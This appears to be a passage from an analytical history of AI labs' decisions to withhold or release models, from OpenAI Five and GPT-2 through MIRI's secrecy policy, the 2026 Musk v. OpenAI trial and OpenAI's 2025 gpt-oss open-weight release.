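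OpenAI Five consisted of five copies of one neural network that played the video game Dota 2 as a team. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to see whether people could find a reliable way to beat it (OpenAI, 2019). They mostly couldn't, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reported that December that it had won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although 3,140 of those wins were games that the human players had abandoned.

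In the April announcement OpenAI promised a technical analysis, which became the December paper, but did not promise code or weights. It said it would keep working with Dota 2 "within OpenAI" and called the game a better research environment than the standard ones. The tone differed from 2016, when OpenAI had announced Universe as a collection of games for everyone. OpenAI could not release Dota 2 itself, which belongs to the games company Valve, but it could have published the software that connected its agents to the game.

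The weights were an odd case. The network had only about 159 million parameters, a tenth as many as GPT-2, so the file would have been small and easy to run. Producing it, however, took an enormous amount of play. Berner and colleagues put the training at about 770 petaflop/s-days, which converts as follows:

770 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 6.7 × 10²² operations

That is about 27 times the compute for GPT-2 and a fifth of the compute for GPT-3. If OpenAI wanted to withhold whatever was expensive to copy, this work was an obvious candidate. But it would not have given OpenAI much of a lead over its richest rivals, since Berner and colleagues noted that other recent projects had matched or slightly exceeded the scale of this one.

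OpenAI may also have withheld its Dota 2 weights because they would soon have stopped working properly with the current version of the game. Valve kept changing the game, and OpenAI had to adapt its network about every two weeks, the last time eight days before the match against OG. Cheating may have been another concern, since the game's 2019 championship had a prize pool of more than $35 million, though OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

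OpenAI's Dota project was closed from the start, when OpenAI was still a charity, and this is the strongest evidence against blaming investors for keeping it closed. When OpenAI's earlier bot won one-on-one matches in August 2017, OpenAI did not release its code with the result either.

The risk of misuse doesn't explain well which of these models OpenAI released, since it released Jukebox, the one that could imitate real singers. Cost doesn't explain it either, unless MuseNet was unexpectedly expensive. Market value explains the decisions about Jukebox and the small GPT-3 models, but not the decision to withhold the Dota model, which nobody was likely to buy. In April 2019, OpenAI let people use MuseNet and the Dota model on its own computers without giving them copies, as it did with the GPT-3 API it announced fourteen months later.

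### What the big companies kept back

Google, Microsoft and Facebook also quietly decided not to release certain models because of the risks, according to Shevlane. The table shows five company models and Grover, a fake-news generator from the University of Washington and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

| Date | Model and laboratory | Released | Withheld | Reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
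| May 2019 | Grover (University of Washington, Allen Institute) | Paper, training code, small generators, all detectors | Larger generators; the largest came out in September | Other researchers' worries |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | Paper, training code | Weights | Bad publicity, according to an OpenAI employee |
| September 2019 | CTRL (Salesforce) | Paper, code, weights | | |
| November 2019 | DialoGPT (Microsoft) | Paper, weights, most of the code | Code for producing replies | Possible offensive output |
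| January 2020 | Meena (Google) | Paper | Weights | Safety and bias |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | Announcement | Weights | Risks of text generation, according to an OpenAI employee |

Meena was a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on social media conversations. Google's researchers wrote that they were not yet offering even a demo because they were working on safety and bias. They were considering whether to release the weights and thought they might do so within months. Google had released BERT, an earlier language model that was much weaker at writing and so less useful than a chatbot to someone who wants to flood a forum with abuse.

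The reasons in the table for Nvidia and Turing-NLG are less reliable. Shevlane could not interview the people behind these decisions, so he relied on Cameron, the pseudonymous senior employee at OpenAI. Cameron was in touch with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and may well have known the reasons for Turing-NLG. But he also believed that OpenAI had made it harder for everyone else to release models without comment. "We've changed the press dynamics," he said. That belief likely inclined him to see OpenAI's influence in what others did.

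Nvidia's commercial interests could explain why it published the code for Megatron-LM but not the trained weights. The model had 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, and the hard part was dividing the training among many GPUs, which the published code did. One of the Brown students who had replicated GPT-2 told Shevlane that with this code and enough money, a high-school student could train such a model. Nvidia's head of research described part of his organisation's job as developing software that needs GPUs, to increase demand for them. Training code increases that demand more than finished weights do, because anyone who downloads the weights can skip the training.

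OpenAI wrote that most of the research effort behind OpenAI Five had gone into reaching and using such a large scale, through a training system called Rapid. It reused Rapid to teach a robot hand to turn a block. Nvidia gave away roughly this kind of engineering, but OpenAI had no chips to sell and so lacked Nvidia's reason to do the same. OpenAI did describe Rapid in its paper, which suggests it was not determined to keep the system secret, but rivals still had to build their own.

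Microsoft researchers trained the chatbot DialoGPT on Reddit conversations and warned that its replies might be offensive or biased, or might agree with unethical statements. They published the model's weights but withheld a small amount of code needed to produce replies. Other people had already written equivalent code, and one of the model's creators linked to it from the project's own page, so the omission seems unlikely to have stopped anyone. Microsoft may have withheld the code to avoid responsibility for what the chatbot wrote.

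Three months later Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a model with 17 billion parameters, but did not release the weights. Microsoft's corporate structure had not changed in that time. Turing-NLG was far larger, though, and Microsoft had by then invested in OpenAI and wanted to build its own business around language models. Risk and commercial interest had both increased, so either could explain the decision.

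Facebook's researchers helped build Pluribus, a program that beat the best human players at poker, but did not publish the model. According to a press report cited by Shevlane, they feared that people would use it to cheat at online poker. The likely victims and the money at stake were obvious. It was harder to agree on how careful to be with a general language model, because the danger was vaguer.

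Smaller companies followed OpenAI for less serious reasons. Hugging Face trained its own version of GPT-2 and announced in May 2019 that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its employees told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair to OpenAI, since Hugging Face had borrowed so much from its work, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but it also waited, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question.

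Companies can also withhold research more easily than universities can. Their researchers usually have to submit papers for internal review, and managers can stop publication. A doctoral student told Shevlane that a company paying someone $200,000 a year could expect them to follow its norms. Universities have much less control over their staff, and there are many universities. ICML 2020, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Of these papers, 54% had only academic affiliations and 8% had only industry affiliations.

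A company can also use the review process that holds back dangerous models to block warnings about them and protect itself from embarrassment. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many onlookers suspected it wanted to suppress criticism. Gebru left over the dispute.

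### The case for releasing Grover and CTRL

Rowan Zellers and his team built Grover between April and late May 2019. They trained it on news articles together with details such as each article's headline and web address. A user could supply an invented headline and the address of a newspaper's site, and the model would write a false story to match. This made Grover easier to direct than GPT-2, and it needed fewer attempts to produce something realistic. In the team's tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda.

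Zellers thought withholding such generators was the dangerous choice, because propagandists would build them anyway. His team had made a good detector by adapting Grover itself, so researchers needed access to the generator to build the best defence.

Shevlane tested this argument with an analogy. He asked why giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world more dangerous, when releasing Grover with its detector was supposed to make it safer. Zellers agreed that he would not give machine guns to everyone, but said he would give them to researchers so that they could work on defences. That answer is reasonable, but it supports sharing a model with researchers rather than publishing it.

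At first, Zellers gave the largest generator to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names online. He said a university address probably helped. An impostor could have passed this check easily. The team had also published the training code and all the detectors from the start. Each detector was an adapted generator, so an attacker might have been able to recover a generator from a detector.

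Zellers himself thought the detectors were already a good enough defence and seems to have been willing to publish everything at once. But he had heard that some people in his field considered such models dangerous, and he worried that a full release might "rub people the wrong way". By September several other large language models were public, and the team released the largest generator, arguing that it could now do little extra harm.

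That same month, Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Its researchers had designed it to be easy to control, so a user could ask, for example, for text in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Some critics had dismissed the fears about GPT-2 because nobody could control what it wrote, a limitation that CTRL largely removed.

According to Shevlane, its researchers gave three arguments for the release: other scientists needed the model to reproduce the results; researchers working on defences needed it too, much as Zellers had argued; and voluntary moratoriums by scientists were not an adequate way to govern misuse. The first argument is sound, though it applies to every model, including very dangerous ones. The third is weaker than it looks, because a delay that is inadequate as a whole policy may still do some good until there is a better one.

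Salesforce's researchers had discussed CTRL's release with the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and charities, but not with OpenAI's policy team. They asked users not to promote violence, hatred or environmental destruction with the model, among other things, and admitted that this request had "no legal force". Publishing CTRL gave the researchers a well-known result and did little harm to Salesforce's business, because the company sold business software, not access to language models.

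### A nonprofit that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the nonprofit whose researcher Buck persuaded Connor Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2. In November 2018, four months before OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, MIRI decided to make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". New results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit they expected. This reversed the normal practice in science, which is to publish unless there is a reason not to.

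MIRI works on the theory of how to make very capable AI systems do what their builders want. Nate Soares, the main author of the *2018 update* (2018), called MIRI's aim "deconfusion", meaning getting to where people can think about a subject without talking nonsense. He worried that the resulting ideas might also help people build more powerful AI before anyone could control it.

He used two examples from mathematics to show why this is hard to judge. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, which shows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but not faster. If MIRI's results were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of machine learning, though nobody could have predicted an image classifier from it. MIRI did not know which example its ideas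 would resemble, and it might take years to find out.

Soares also expected secrecy to speed up the work. He wrote that researchers who might have to publish an idea avoided thinking about anything that could turn out to be dangerous, which ruled out many of the ideas they most needed. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would leave the room, though this evidence rests on their own impressions. He also thought outsiders would lose little by not seeing half-finished ideas, just as most physicists had little use for Michael Faraday's laboratory notes and could wait for James Clerk Maxwell's equations.

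MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, get outside criticism, work with others on the same problems, and raise money, since donors would find it difficult to tell whether the work was any good. Soares wrote that these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. Money had since become less of a problem. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), published six months after the announcement, reported that recruiting was going well, but most of the year it covered came before the announcement.

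MIRI had no investors and no product, so its decision shows that people can sincerely choose secrecy because they fear what advanced AI will do. This makes it easier to believe that some people at OpenAI had the same motive, but it does not show that OpenAI's releases followed from that motive. MIRI held back ideas because it feared they would speed up the development of dangerous AI, whereas OpenAI published the ideas behind GPT-3 and withheld the weights.

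Someone who feared a race to AGI would have wanted to keep the GPT-3 paper secret, but OpenAI published it after a delay of a few months. Withholding the weights makes more sense as a way to guard against fraud and propaganda, or to protect a business.

### Legal form and sources of income

Whether a lab belonged to a company or a charity is a poor guide to what it published. Salesforce, a listed company, released all of CTRL. Among the nonprofits, MIRI kept most of its new work private, but the Allen Institute helped publish a fake-news generator. Microsoft and Google each released one language model and withheld another, and OpenAI similarly released Jukebox but withheld GPT-3.

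How a laboratory funds its work seems to matter more. MIRI expected secrecy to reduce donations, because donors want to see what they are paying for. A company that sells access to a model loses customers by being open, whereas Nvidia gains from publishing tools because it earns money when other people train models. These incentives exist even if no investor asks for secrecy. When OpenAI moved from donations to licences and sales, it stood to lose less money from secrecy and more from openness.

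This slightly supports the explanation based on OpenAI's legal structure, because OpenAI needed a new legal form to take investors' money. But a charity selling access to GPT-3 would have had much the same reason to keep the weights private.

These comparisons cover only about a dozen decisions. The models differ greatly in size and purpose, and some of the reasons come from people at a different company. After February 2019, Hugging Face and AI21 Labs delayed releases because OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, and the same episode may have influenced Nvidia and Microsoft. Since some of the laboratories' behaviour was a response to OpenAI, it can't show what OpenAI would have done without investors. MIRI made its decision three months before GPT-2, so it wasn't responding to that episode, but it had no large language model to release.

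## How the change was explained later: the Musk lawsuit and the open weights of 2025

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early plans and finances comes from the case, but the jury never had to decide why OpenAI had stopped releasing its language models. OpenAI's leaders discussed their reasons elsewhere. In August 2025, the company released two language models with open weights, its first since GPT-2.

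### What Musk claimed about openness

Musk relied on charitable trust law, which requires a charity that accepts money for a particular purpose to use it for that purpose. He had donated $38 million, and he claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached the trust his donations created and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. According to The Free Press Journal, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

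According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued in closing that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology or prioritise safety, as OpenAI's founding charter required. If he meant the certificate of incorporation, it required only that OpenAI "seek to" open-source its technology.

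Musk testified that he had come up with OpenAI's name, "which means open source", as Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported in live coverage for The Verge. OpenAI's lawyers confronted him with his "Yup" to Sutskever's email of January 2016. They also asked whether he had had a lawyer set terms for his donations. He said he had not, but that the founding charter ruled out financial benefit to any person. That clause is firm, but it concerns money, not publishing. Musk's former chief of staff testified that he had not heard of any conditions on the donations.

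OpenAI's lawyers also accused Musk of hypocrisy. Asked whether his company xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok model, he replied, "No, but it will." Brockman testified that Tesla had never considered open-sourcing its technology, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. The testimony damaged Musk's credibility as a witness, but his conduct at other companies is not evidence of what OpenAI owed the public or why it withheld GPT-3.

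Musk accepted in principle that OpenAI could take investors' money through a capped-profit company. Local News Matters reported that he testified that the investments of 2019 and 2021 had not troubled him, because a cap on returns was consistent with a charitable mission unless it was so high that profits were effectively unlimited. The trial was therefore a poor test of the structure explanation.

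### Why both sides cared about dates

Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. Depending on the claim, he had to show that the harm occurred after August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI's decisions about GPT-2 and GPT-3, and its exclusive licence to Microsoft, all came before August 2021.

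This gave Musk's side a reason to date OpenAI's change late. Molo said in his opening statement that OpenAI had broken its commitments with a Microsoft deal that became known in 2022, after which it was no longer open source, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). This is hard to accept as history, because by 2022 OpenAI had been withholding GPT-3's weights for about two years, and Musk had publicly called the licence "the opposite of open" in September 2020.

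Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, read that tweet back to him. Musk said he had meant it at the time, but that Altman had then reassured him that OpenAI was free to release its technology to the public. Altman's texts from October 2020 support this claim only for access through the API.

OpenAI had the opposite incentive, to make its transformation look early and obvious, because, as The American Bazaar reported, it argued that any harm had occurred before 2021. Neither side's account of when OpenAI changed is neutral, so the sequence of events has to come from documents written at the time.

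### What the trial left out

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept the trial away from the question of whether secrecy made anyone safer. She barred testimony about catastrophe or extinction and told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI". That was sensible in a case about a charitable trust, but it meant that jurors did not hear a full argument about OpenAI's main public reason for withholding GPT-2. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director and safety researcher, did testify that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety. He joined the board in August 2024, so he could not speak from experience about 2019 or 2020. (KTVU's *Live updates*, which reported his testimony, gives his first name as Jeremy.)

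Local News Matters' accounts of Musk's and Brockman's testimony mention GPT-3 only in connection with Microsoft's licence and do not mention GPT-2.

OpenAI may have come closest to giving a commercial reason in its closing argument. According to KTVU's summary, OpenAI said it removed the open-source aim from its certificate to avoid speeding up its competitors. The passage is garbled, though, and dates the amendment to 2022, when OpenAI actually made it in April 2020. Even an accurate version would be ambiguous, because someone who feared a race to AGI would also have a reason not to speed up competitors.

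The unsealed documents are more useful than the testimony, particularly on Microsoft. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reprinted parts of a filing by Musk's lawyers. According to that filing, Kevin Scott told Nadella in November 2018 that OpenAI's new structure offered "a commercial vehicle for monetizing Open AI IP". Microsoft's board then approved $2 billion, but the company invested only $1 billion at first, hoping a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize".

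If the filing is accurate, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, wanted it to sell products in 2019, which strengthens the structure explanation for GPT-3. But that would not mean that Microsoft asked OpenAI to keep any particular model secret. According to KTVU, Scott said at the trial that Microsoft had invested without expecting profits. That is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2018, though he may have meant that profits from the stake itself were not the main reason to invest.

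The filing also bears on whether Microsoft had a right to GPT-3 before OpenAI published the paper. Musk's lawyers wrote that the 2019 agreement gave Microsoft a licence to a single OpenAI model, and that Microsoft gained the right to commercialise every model short of AGI only in 2021. This fits Brockman's claim in 2019 that OpenAI could choose what to license, and makes it less likely that OpenAI had already promised GPT-3 to Microsoft when it withheld the weights in May 2020. But Musk's lawyers had reason to make the later deals look much broader than the first, because the first was too old to sue over.

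Both sides also quoted selectively. Musk said in his filing that he had insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI published the notes of the September 2017 call, and the longer quotation changes the meaning, because Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a company. OpenAI had quoted Sutskever's 2016 email in much the same selective way.

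The witnesses had a lot of money at stake. Brockman's share of OpenAI was worth close to $30 billion, and Musk owned a competitor. In an August 2017 journal entry, Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" He testified that the mission came first but that the money had mattered too. This is good evidence that, before OpenAI LP existed, at least one leader had a personal financial motive for wanting a for-profit company, but not that the motive affected what OpenAI published.

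### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limits. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had promised to be open or had broken that promise.

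Both sides claimed more than the verdict established. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the summer of 2026, International Business Times still described the appeal as something he had vowed to do. It reported that an appeal was under way in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. Two law academics writing in Down To Earth expect the court to consider only a narrow question in Musk's own case, perhaps when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed.

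### What OpenAI's leaders said about competition

Outside the courtroom, OpenAI's leaders have been franker about competition. In 2022 they were worried about Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion. In text messages that Heath reprinted, Sutskever complained that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, who became chief technology officer that year, wanted to get OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible, partly to keep the company's lead. But she objected to rushing out a release within weeks just because Stability was about to publish something similar.

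These messages were chosen by lawyers but not written for a jury. They are consistent with Altman's proposal to the board that October to release a small model before Stability did. By 2022, OpenAI's leaders saw openness as something that could hurt a rival.

In March 2023 OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. It had disclosed these details for GPT-3, though it withheld the weights of both models.

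Sutskever told The Verge that month that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly, because AGI would be too powerful to open-source. He also said that competition was, for the time being, a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety. The admission is believable because safety was the more flattering reason, and he could have given only that one. But he was talking about GPT-4, a few months after ChatGPT had set off a commercial race. His answer is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives in February 2019, when it was still publishing its methods.

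Altman took a different view on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's own. Answering questions on Reddit, he wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a new strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the top priority. He did not explain why OpenAI had been on the wrong side. His reply was short, and he wrote it while a competitor was winning praise for openness, so it is weak evidence about decisions made five years earlier.

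### The open weights of August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Anyone can download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to change and sell them. OpenAI did not release the training data. The smaller model can run on a good laptop and the larger one on a single high-end GPU, so the old argument that outsiders could not run such a model no longer applied.

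Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, pointing out that OpenAI could not take weights back once they were out. In the main test, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model dangerous by fine-tuning it on biology and computer hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. The resulting model did not reach the level that OpenAI classes as "High" risk, and in biology it was only slightly better than open models already available. The comparison with existing open models recalls OpenAI's reasoning during GPT-2's staged release.

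OpenAI said it wanted to help people and organisations that could not afford hosted models or needed to run models on their own machines. It also wanted developers to build on American models. By then, Chinese companies were publishing many of the best open models, so this reason was competitive as well as political.

OpenAI had far more investors in 2025 than when it withheld GPT-3. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and in May 2026 Altman testified that OpenAI had raised about $175 billion (Lopatto, 2026). Yet OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in 2022 and those of gpt-oss in 2025, which suggests that investors' money did not simply make it secretive.

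The gpt-oss release is still consistent with a narrower version of the structure explanation, in which OpenAI keeps private whatever currently earns the most and releases other models when that helps the business. OpenAI reported that the larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, which it was selling at the time, but two days later it launched the much stronger GPT-5 and kept those weights private. A company with investors can afford to give away a model it is about to surpass, particularly if doing so takes users from a rival. The competition-and-cost explanation predicts the same behavior, so the release doesn't favor either explanation.

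Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is a better clue. When the companies revised it in October 2025, they announced that OpenAI was now able to release open-weight models meeting certain capability criteria. The word "now" suggests that an earlier version of the contract had restricted such releases, though OpenAI had published gpt-oss two months before, perhaps with Microsoft's consent. Microsoft, an investor, may therefore have had a formal say at some point in whether OpenAI released its weights. Neither company said when any restriction began, and GeekWire's account of the 2019 agreement does not mention one.
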